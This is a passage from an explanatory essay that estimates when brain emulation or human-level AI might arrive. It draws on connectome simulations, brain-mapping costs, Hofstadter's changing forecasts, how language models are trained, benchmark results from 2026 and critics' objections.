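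The model's input comes from the connectome. If one neuron has 20 synapses onto another and uses an excitatory transmitter, each pulse has a strength of 20*W*. If it has 5 synapses and uses an inhibitory transmitter, the strength is −5*W*. *W* is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number the modellers had to fit. They chose it so that when the sugar-tasting neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

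They then tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming. They activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Some of these experiments used light to activate the same neurons. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. It also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons, whose role had been unclear, inhibits feeding. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 survey that reports these results, so the survey isn't an independent assessment of his model. But a second study used the model to help find two ways in which flies stop walking.

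These results count against the strongest version of Rose's and Loeb's argument. The model has no gap junctions, no learning and hardly any of the chemistry that changes how neurons respond, yet it predicted much of what two real circuits do. But the tests covered fairly direct responses to touch and taste, for which the missing processes may matter least. Also, many real neurons fire all the time, while the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so an inhibitory neuron in the model has nothing to suppress unless another input is active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural level.

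Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found a different way to make up for missing measurements. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement in film clips. Training adjusted the unknown properties of each type of neuron but kept the fly's pattern of connections. The trained network reproduced well-known features of the real one, including neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction. It did worse when the researchers changed the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition. Wiring alone had not been enough to determine how the fly detects motion, but combining it with knowledge of the circuit's purpose explained much more. This method is harder to apply to parts of the brain whose purpose nobody can state so precisely.

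Lifelike movement is poor evidence that someone has emulated a fly. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes sharp turns much as real flies do. The artificial neural network that controls it learned by imitation and by trial and error, without using the fly's wiring. Anyone claiming to have emulated a fly would need to show that silencing particular neurons has the same effect in the model as in the animal, on behaviour they hadn't used to adjust the model.

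### Recording and mapping the same brain

The most useful data would come from recording a brain's activity and then mapping the connections in that same brain. The zebrafish larva offers the best chance of doing this for nearly a whole vertebrate brain. It has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can image most of them in the living animal with a microscope. In one experiment, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons for two hours while a larva responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They took only one image a second, which is too slow to show individual pulses. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome of the same fish within about a year.

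The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over nearly 20 hours, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The results, published in 2025, cover about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. But the tissue is only about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and by January 2025 people had corrected the tracings of the long outgoing fibres for only about 1,700 of the neurons.

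Recording is the main difficulty in extending this to a whole mouse brain. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Across all methods, the amount of data researchers can record from neurons at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. At that pace, going from the million or so neurons now possible in a mouse to the 86 billion in a human brain would take just over 40 years. But the trend can't continue that far with light, and other methods need electrodes in the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible.

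If they are right, anyone who wants to emulate a human brain will have to work out how its neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Researchers would learn the rules in animals whose brains they can both record and map, then apply those rules to people. The mouse would be the first serious test of this plan, because its brain is already too large to record completely.

### Simulations with more neurons and less accurate wiring

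Some models are much larger than the fly's, but nobody has measured the wiring they represent. The Blue Brain Project, which began before large connectomes existed, modelled 4.2 million neurons in part of a rat's cortex. It generated the neurons' shapes by computer, placed them in a virtual block of tissue and connected them where their branches came close together. It then removed connections until their density matched measurements from real brains. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain that is "realistically connected in the statistical sense". A model with realistic connection statistics may still be useless as a guide to the wiring of any real brain.

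In a 2020 model of mouse visual cortex from Paul Allen's institute, neurons fired at realistic rates in response to moving stripes. But a later study found that the electrical currents at different depths in the model didn't match those in real mice. To match them, the modellers had to change the strengths of the connections and add feedback from other brain areas.

The largest model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the Digital Twin Brain, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a person. Its builders took the density of neurons and the likelihood of connections between regions from brain scans with a resolution of 3-millimetre cubes. An average cube holds almost 2 million neurons, so the scans don't show which neurons connect to each other. The builders then adjusted the model until its activity matched a person's brain scans fairly well. Matching scans is a much easier test than predicting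 what happens when someone silences a single type of neuron.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Measured, with fitted strengths | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Shiu's fly model | Over 127,000 | Measured, with one fitted strength | Effects of activating and silencing neurons |
| Allen Institute mouse cortex | About 230,000 | Inferred from several sets of measurements | Firing in response to moving stripes |
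| Blue Brain rat cortex | 4.2 million | Inferred from the shapes of neurons | Repeats of laboratory experiments |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | Inferred from brain scans | Resemblance to brain scans |

The Digital Twin Brain gives some idea of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. It had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain on about 14,000 graphics processors. Running in real time with the quadrillion synapses in Horgan's article would take about 1,400 times as much computing power, or between ten and eleven doublings. At one doubling every two years, that is about 21 years. This estimate applies only to very simple neurons; more detailed ones, with several kinds of ion channel, can take a hundred times as much computation, which would add another 13 years or so. Computing power would be a much longer obstacle only if a copy had to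 follow individual molecules. Simulations at that level usually cover a few millionths of a second at most, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron that way for any useful length of time.

### How long it would take to map a human brain

In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed during epilepsy surgery. The sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and its images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. By publication, people had fully checked 104 of the neurons.

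The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and a microscope needs to record points about 10 to 20 nanometres apart to follow them. At a spacing of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points and a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million points a second, allowing for interruptions. One microscope would take about 190,000 years to scan the whole brain at the higher speed. Finishing in ten years would require about 19,000 microscopes at the higher speed or 38,000 at the lower, which is consistent with the published estimate of 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues cite.

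An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. Buying 30,000 of them and running them for a decade would therefore cost between $45 billion and $1.3 trillion. But the hourly running costs in the same survey, $1,000 to $5,000 per microscope, imply a total of $2.6 trillion to $13 trillion. Such a wide range is a sign that nobody has planned the project in detail.

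Checking the software's tracing could cost even more. Correcting one large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. At that price, correcting the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would cost $6.4 trillion, and the rest of the brain has another 70 billion. Checking is also the part of the work that is improving fastest. PATHFINDER, a system Januszewski and colleagues described in 2025, reportedly lets people check neurons 84 times as fast. If it did as well on human tissue, the cost for the cortex would fall to about $76 billion.

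Other kinds of microscope may be cheaper. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue enough for an ordinary light microscope to show individual synapses. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one such microscope would need about 890,000 years for a human brain, nearly five times as long as the best electron microscope, but it costs far less. The method also preserves proteins that show each synapse's type, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

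X-ray imaging is much faster but shows less detail. An international project called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, imaging the brain would take a little over two years. But 300 nanometres is too coarse to follow the thinnest fibres. Recording a point every 10 nanometres would require 30 times as many points in each direction, or 27,000 times as many in total.

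Past progress gives two rough estimates of when a human brain could be reconstructed for $10 billion. After adjusting for inflation, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish larva over roughly 40 years, halving about every five and a half years. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the trend continued, the cost would fall to $10 billion in the late 2070s, or in the mid-2090s if it started from $1,000 a neuron, which is more realistic for a mammal.

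The other estimate uses the size of the largest complete connectome, which grew from about 300 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, reaching the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take another 19 doublings, or 82 years, until about 2106. Both estimates extrapolate from very few data points, taken from different animals. A large government programme could bring the date forward by decades, while a lack of interest could delay it indefinitely. Still, neither estimate puts the map several centuries away.

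### "Another couple of centuries"

In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) used the worm to make fun of people who hope to live on as software. He wrote that hundreds of people had spent thirty years trying to understand its 302 neurons, and that the OpenWorm project was, by its own account, "not yet half way there". He concluded that simulating a human brain, with some 100 billion neurons, was quite a way off. Anyone relying on the singularity to upload them to a brain simulation, he wrote, should try to hold off on dying for "another couple of centuries".

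Brooks was partly joking and didn't calculate the figure. He can't have meant that the time needed is proportional to the number of neurons, because at thirty years for 302 neurons, a human brain would take more than 8 billion years. Taken literally, his remark puts the first upload at about 2217. If a complete map of a human brain arrives around 2106, researchers would have 111 years to turn it into a working copy.

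A long wait between a human connectome and a working model wouldn't be absurd, since the worm's map is almost forty years old and there is still no complete model of the worm. The fly suggests a shorter wait. Shiu's model came out in the same year as the fly connectome, because by then its builders had decades of experiments on flies, software that could predict each neuron's transmitter, and computers that could easily run the model. A team with a human connectome would have similar advantages, along with whatever rules researchers had learned from fish and mice. But it would be at a great disadvantage because it could never test most of its predictions by silencing neurons in living people.

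Uploading a person is also harder than emulating a typical human brain, because the copy would have to keep that person's memories, and nobody yet knows which physical details store them. A good set of images might capture a memory if the sizes of the synapses are enough to store it, but not if it also depends on the states of particular molecules.

Brooks's advice also has a practical problem. Every method that can now map a brain at the level of synapses works only on dead, chemically preserved tissue. A person who wanted an upload would have to die first in any case, and could do so long before the technology was ready if the preserved brain kept the necessary details, which no one can yet test.

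"A couple of centuries" is thus a defensible guess for how long it will take to upload a person, though one century fits the evidence at least as well. For emulating a typical human brain, a reasonable central estimate is the early twenty-second century, give or take many decades. These estimates apply to human-level AI only if engineers have to build it by copying a brain.

Research on the worm could narrow the range much sooner. Its nervous system is small enough for researchers to record, stimulate and map nearly every neuron, measure the neuropeptides, and run a detailed model on an ordinary computer. If a model built from such data could learn to avoid a harmful smell as real worms do, the remaining work on larger brains would seem mainly a matter of scale and money. If a well-funded attempt failed, the current understanding of how neurons work would be missing something essential, and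 estimates based on scanning speeds would be far too short.

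## Language models and Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Allen and Greaves listed building an intelligent machine from scratch as an alternative to copying a brain. Language models are the most successful attempt at this so far. They are neural networks trained to predict text, and developers built the first large ones without a connectome or a theory of how the brain thinks. The results changed the mind of Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2008 had given the clearest statement of the view that a singularity is centuries away.

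### What Hofstadter believed in 2008

Hofstadter studies thinking at Indiana University and won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless parts. IEEE Spectrum printed his full answer alongside *Can Machines Be Conscious?* by Koch and Tononi (2008). He wrote that life and intelligence are "far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe", so he doubted that a singularity would come "in the next couple of centuries". He saw no obstacle in principle, expected machines to become conscious one day, and thought that people might then die out.

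Hofstadter explained his long estimates to Amy Jo Kim in a 2023 podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*. He had learned to program at 15, around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. Artificial intelligence seemed to him to be the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, a goal that felt "infinitely far away". He thought it would take hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind to appear.

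This was an impression of distance, and Hofstadter did not estimate how much work remained or how fast it was going. The impression also came from one way of making programs, in which a person writes every rule. His wishes may have contributed too. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes another interview from that year, in which he said that he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid". Such a wish makes it easier to accept a distant date without a calculation, though the date may still be right.

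### From centuries to "no idea"

Hofstadter remained sceptical for more than a decade. In 2018 he wrote that Google Translate and similar programs lacked understanding, according to Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*. When OpenAI's GPT-3 was among the best language models, he and a colleague, David Bender, tested it with absurd questions. It answered that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Golden Gate Bridge made its second journey across Egypt in October 2016. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 gave no sign of recognizing that the questions made no sense. He thought a machine that knew itself as people do was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to this because his record as a forecaster was unimpressive.

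Hofstadter changed his mind after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He told Kim that machines might soon eclipse humanity. Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had "no idea". When she asked what frightened him, he said some of his most basic beliefs about the world were collapsing. The main reason he gave for changing his mind was the pace of progress. Programs had beaten the best players at chess and then Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions in ordinary language and begun to write poetry. Chess can't have been decisive, because Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, eleven years before Hofstadter spoke of centuries.

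He was also surprised by the models' design, because he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals pass only one way, from input to output. In his own theory, a self arises from a "strange loop," in which a system represents itself. But the networks are less one-directional than he suggested. Signals pass one way while the network computes a single word, but the program then adds that word to the input and runs the network again. Over a long answer, the model works from its own earlier output, rather as a person works from notes.

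Hofstadter also had an argument for crediting the models with some thought. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and concluded that its words meant nothing because they didn't correspond to anything in the world. He told Kim that a system's words do have meaning if they correspond to real things consistently and over a long time. Meaning, he argued, implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew where on it the models were. They still produced nonsense, such as a ChatGPT "proof" he had seen that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4.

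His later statements are more mixed than the interview suggests. Within weeks he attacked GPT-4 in The Atlantic. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that GPT-4 had explained, in his voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and that he called the result "a travesty from top to bottom". In a letter that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter answered a reader who believed chatbots had become conscious. He said he had received dozens of similar messages and had found nothing in the chatbots' writing about consciousness that resembled "genuine thinking". He warned the reader about the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words sound right.

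In June 2025 he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a singularity was "very possible". He could not give a time frame, but he did not return to his earlier estimate of centuries. He recalled an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether machines that succeeded humanity would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and now he was wondering about 2033. These changes show how loosely he held his dates, although a title isn't a forecast. The revised title put the question about a century ahead in the 1990s, yet in 2008 he doubted that two centuries would be enough. In late 2025 Somers quoted him saying that the systems could be called thinking, "just in a somewhat alien way".

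Most of these statements are compatible if something can think without having a self. Hofstadter came to believe that language models do something like thinking, but he doubted that there is a self behind what they write about their inner lives. A singularity in Good's sense requires thinking but not a self.

Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence for any particular date, because the figures of five and 20 years are based on no more calculation than the figure of two centuries was. But it does count against the estimate of centuries. He had based that estimate on the belief that rigid machines would take that long to become fluid, and he later reported that they had become fluid in his lifetime.

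### How a language model is trained

Programs became fluid when developers stopped writing the rules themselves. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, explains how developers train a language model. They give a neural network a passage of text with the next word missing. The network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of simulated neurons. It then produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

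Suppose the passage is "She couldn't lift the suitcase because it was too", and the next word is "heavy". If the network gives "heavy" a probability *p*, developers usually score the error as

*L* = −ln *p*

so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, and a probability of 1 gives an error of zero. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each weight (the strength of a connection between two simulated neurons) would affect the error. The training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

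new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After one adjustment, "heavy" might have a probability of 0.201. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, most of them weights of this kind.

The designers choose the vocabulary, the number and arrangement of the layers, the measure of error, the size of the steps and the text, but they don't enter the rules of grammar, the capital of Italy or a way to find a rhyme. If the finished network contains any of these, it learned them by reducing its errors. Somers gives the standard example of what the vectors represent. If you subtract the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and add the one for "Italy", the nearest other vector is the one for "Rome". Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and the relation between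 a country and its capital becomes a direction in the space of vectors.

Somers argues that a language model can't simply have stored its training text, since the open model DeepSeek is about one six-hundredth the size of the text it was trained on. It has to keep what many passages have in common, and the most compact way to keep arithmetic, for example, is as a method of calculation. This argument doesn't rule out that the model has memorized a great deal, or that it uses a crude rule where a person would use a sound one.

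Researchers at Anthropic have identified some of what their Claude models learn in training by examining the models' internal workings. When Claude completes a rhyming couplet, for example, parts of the network that represent possible rhyme words become active before it begins the second line, and it then writes the line to lead up to the chosen word. The researchers count this as evidence that Claude can plan, which critics had argued was impossible for a program that produces its answer one word at a time. Somers notes that the research had not been peer reviewed.

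Text prediction alone doesn't produce a useful assistant. Developers train the model further on conversations and instructions. They also pay people to choose the best of several answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. For mathematics and programming, they can let the model attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that a computer confirms are correct. This method matters for the dispute over timing because it doesn't need a person who already knows how to solve the problem.

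### How much the models owe to the brain

Brain science contributed one early idea, that learning is a change in the strength of connections between neurons. In the 1980s a group that included the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton applied this idea to networks of simple units, with which they tried to simulate thinking. Neuroscientists had known the idea for decades, and it is a very small part of what Allen thought engineers would need. The later gains came mainly from larger networks, more text, faster chips and better designs.

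Since then, researchers have often used the models to learn about the brain. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao told Somers that people had learned more about the essence of intelligence from machine learning than from a hundred years of neuroscience. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT uses language models to study how the brain processes language. If Tsao is even partly right, Allen had the order backwards for at least one kind of intelligence, since a working machine came first and the scientific understanding is following.

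In 1988 Hofstadter wrote the foreword to a book by Pentti Kanerva, who proposed that the brain stores memories as points in a space with a great many dimensions, so that one memory calls up others nearby. Hofstadter wrote that Kanerva's research was the first to give him a glimpse of how the brain works as a whole. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has since argued that the mathematics of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, closely approximates Kanerva's. The transformer's designers were trying to improve machine translation, so if Bricken is right, they may have come close to one of the brain's methods without looking for it. But a mathematical resemblance isn't evidence that the brain works this way.

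The models still depend on human brains, because people wrote the text used to train them, and that text contains the results of their thinking. In a sense, developers copied the brain's output instead of its wiring. Such a simple training method could produce such complicated abilities because most of the complexity came from the data. Tests with new problems can help show whether a model can go beyond what people have already written.

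### A picture test from 2008

In an article that appeared beside Hofstadter's answer, Koch and Tononi described a test that no machine of the time could pass. A tester shows the machine a picture and asks for a short description. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*, with a man holding a gun, another man raising his arms, and bottles on shelves. A person sees at once that it is a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and the machine would have to reach the same conclusion. It should also recognize what is missing, such as a getaway car, and explain that the second man has his hands up because the first is pointing a gun at him.

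Koch and Tononi wrote that no program came close, and called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of artificial intelligence. They expected programs to label thousands of common objects very soon, but thought such a program would not recognize the danger in the scene unless someone had written a rule for it. Even with the rule, it might raise a false alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol.

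They considered two ways to build a machine that could pass. They had little hope for copying the brain, and cited the worm with its 302 neurons. They thought it more plausible to start with a simplified design based on a mammal's brain and let it evolve. They also mentioned Tomaso Poggio's vision systems at MIT, in which many layers of neuron-like elements learned to sort photographs into categories. In 2008 these systems were so brittle that they did worse when tested in sunny Southern California instead of cloudy New England. Layered networks that learn from examples were the approach that eventually worked, once engineers could train much larger ones on far more pictures.

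Somers describes a case that resembles the test. A friend of his went into a utility shed to turn on a playground sprinkler and found a maze of old pipes and valves. He sent ChatGPT a photograph and described the problem. ChatGPT identified a device, typical of irrigation systems, that stops water flowing backwards, and suggested that a yellow valve near the bottom probably controlled the flow. He turned the valve and the sprinkler came on. To give that answer, the model had to connect the parts with what they do as well as name them.

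One success doesn't meet Koch and Tononi's standard, which was to match people on every scene, so that a judge couldn't tell the difference. Models still misread pictures in ways that few people would. A fair trial would also need new pictures, since the article's description of the robbery has been public since 2008 and is probably in the training data. But "no machine comes close" stopped being true within about fifteen years, and that didn't require a working model of the worm.

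Koch and Tononi meant this as a test of consciousness, but passing it doesn't settle whether a machine is conscious. They based it on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Under that theory, two machines could describe pictures equally well but differ completely in consciousness because their internal connections differ. Koch later wrote in the subtitle of a book that consciousness "Can't Be Computed", as Communications of the ACM notes. Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* mentions a letter in which 124 scientists called the theory pseudoscience. The test can also miss consciousness, since a baby is presumably conscious but can't describe a robbery.

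### Test results in 2026

By 2026 researchers were giving the models much harder tests. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

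The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch, June 2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But faulty questions can't explain most of the gain. Even if half the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of 2025 would still have failed about nine in ten of the others. A more serious limit is that the problems are already chosen and have definite answers. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and FrontierMath doesn't test that.

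Wide reading helps less with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. In the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best leading model scored half a per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The foundation treats this as the figure for comparing models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's record of the game.

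The same model scored much higher when other software helped it keep track of what had happened. Much of what it lacked, then, was a good way to manage its memory, which engineers can supply. But people need no special software to play the games, and the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

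*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, and METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly changes the rate. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable, because its set contains too few tasks that long.

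A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length. Those tasks also have clear goals and results that METR can score, and much real work has neither. So this horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two days.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, and the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges had already done the research their own way, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the result fits the limits of the other tests. The agents could build and run experiments,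 but their work didn't satisfy experts as research, and Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that can do research as well as engineering.

### Birds, aircraft and the appeal to complexity

Hofstadter told Kim that the success of language models made him feel that the human mind was perhaps not as "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined. But their success doesn't show that the mind is simpler than he thought, just as an airliner crossing the Atlantic doesn't show that seagulls are simple. A machine could match the mind's abilities in a different way, even if the mind is as complex as he thought in 2008.

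Kokotajlo's 2021 comparison of brains with birds and aircraft counts against Hofstadter's 2008 argument as well as Allen's, because it is a general reply to arguments that the brain's complexity puts a machine of equal ability far off. These arguments assume that the ability requires the complexity. The same assumption about birds and flight was false. A bird grows from an egg, repairs itself and finds its own fuel, but to build an aircraft, engineers needed only wings that produced lift, a means of steering and an engine powerful enough for its weight.

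Kokotajlo also explains why complexity is such poor evidence of difficulty. Evolution adds to what is already there and does not favour designs that are easy to understand, so its products are intricate whether or not the job they do is hard. Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks human-level intelligence is equally likely to be hard or fairly easy to build, and then learns that the brain is enormously complex. If they would have expected this with 99 per cent probability in the hard case and 95 per cent in the easy one, the odds move from 1:1 to 99:95, or about 1.04 to 1, so they have learned almost nothing about how long the work will take. Kokotajlo would instead look at the few quantities that seem to matter most. For aircraft that was the power of the engine relative to its weight, and for AI it may be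 the size of the network and the amount of training.

The Wright brothers noticed that birds take off into the wind and twist the tips of their wings to balance, and both observations influenced their gliders. Somers recounts that they then built a six-foot wind tunnel and tested artificial wings under controlled conditions. After that, their gliders flew much better. People could find out exactly how birds fly only well after the brothers had a working aircraft. AI's history has been similar so far. Researchers have borrowed a few ideas from natural intelligence and done a great deal of testing on the artificial version, but they have yet to explain the natural one.

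The comparison with flight has limits. Flight is a single ability that is easy to observe, whereas intelligence is a collection of abilities, and a machine might have most of them but lack one that matters. Aircraft also still can't do everything birds do, such as land on a twig or raise young. One success also doesn't show that other efforts will succeed. Engineers have worked on robot hands for more than sixty years, also without having to copy nature, and are still far from matching human dexterity. So the comparison removes complexity as a reason to expect success to take centuries, but a reason to expect it soon has to come from results.

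Steven Pinker's warning in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* is better than Hofstadter's. He wrote that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem. A fast chip does nothing intelligent without a training method and data. Kokotajlo's two quantities matter only because researchers had found a method that turns more size and training into more ability, and nobody can be sure how much more ability that method can produce.

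### What critics think the models lack

Mitchell doubts that language models will reach human intelligence. In The Yale Review she calls their combination of excellent and puzzlingly bad performance "jagged intelligence". We can safely assume that a person who solves advanced mathematics problems can also solve easy ones, but we can't assume this of a language model. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such remarks were added.

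She also distrusts the test scores. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier ones were in its training data. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions relied partly on rulers, because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside a malignant lesion. And people who design tests for humans assume that the test-taker hasn't memorized much of the internet.

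These criticisms show that the models are less capable than their best scores suggest, so a forecaster who relies on those scores will expect human-level AI too early. They don't identify anything that a later model couldn't do. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly answer them. Its games are new to the player, so memorized answers are little help, yet the best score rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in about half a year. The criticisms would become more serious if models kept making the same elementary mistakes while their scores on new tests rose. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, thinks that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and considers this a fundamental problem. But he runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence, so he evidently expects someone to solve it.

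Mitchell also objects that language models differ in kind from people. People look for information actively, act on the world, have bodies and care what happens to them. A language model has no body, self or desires of its own, so it learns in an entirely different way, and she concludes that whatever model of the world it has is not like ours. Hofstadter makes a similar point in his letter to the reader when he ties being an "I" to suffering, joy and the fear of death. They may well be right that nothing like a human mind will come from text alone. But the prospect of a singularity depends on whether a machine needs such a mind to design better machines. If it does, models will keep failing at some tasks because they lack one. Otherwise, machines could design better machines without becoming humanlike.

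The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the boldest claim of this sort in 2022, when they wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", even if trained until the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, this no longer describes the leading systems, because developers also train them on images and let them practise on problems. But in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, LeCun still called large language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

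His "never" applies only to language models. He thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence if they learn how the physical world works, from video and other sensory data as well as text. If he is right, the wait depends on how quickly researchers can develop that alternative, and many are already working on it. Marcus has similarly long argued that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbols and rules, and in September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. Both men think language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level intelligence, but they dispute only how soon machines will reach it.

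An argument that every machine must differ in kind from a human mind would have to resemble the one Brooks raised in *The Singularity*, where he asked whether some essential aspects of intelligence might not be computable. Vinge conceded that such a limit could stop machines from ever matching people. The evidence for it would be a long plateau in which larger networks, more training and new designs all failed at the same tasks. Someone who thinks a singularity is centuries away would need the plateau to last for most of that time and then end, and neither Hofstadter in 2008 nor any of these critics has given a reason to expect that.

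## A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable, and the replies

Mitchell, LeCun and Marcus base their doubts on the mistakes that language models make. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, make a stronger claim. They say they have proved that training a machine on examples of human behaviour can't produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. If they are right, the fluency of language models is misleading, and more data and faster chips will not be enough to produce one.

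### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Suppose a lock has *n* switches and only one setting opens it. Someone who can only test settings one by one may have to try all 2^*n*. A computer that tried a billion billion settings a second would need about a second for 60 switches, two weeks for 80 and 40,000 years for 100. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more switches in the same time. A method that took *n*³ steps would need a million steps for 100 switches.

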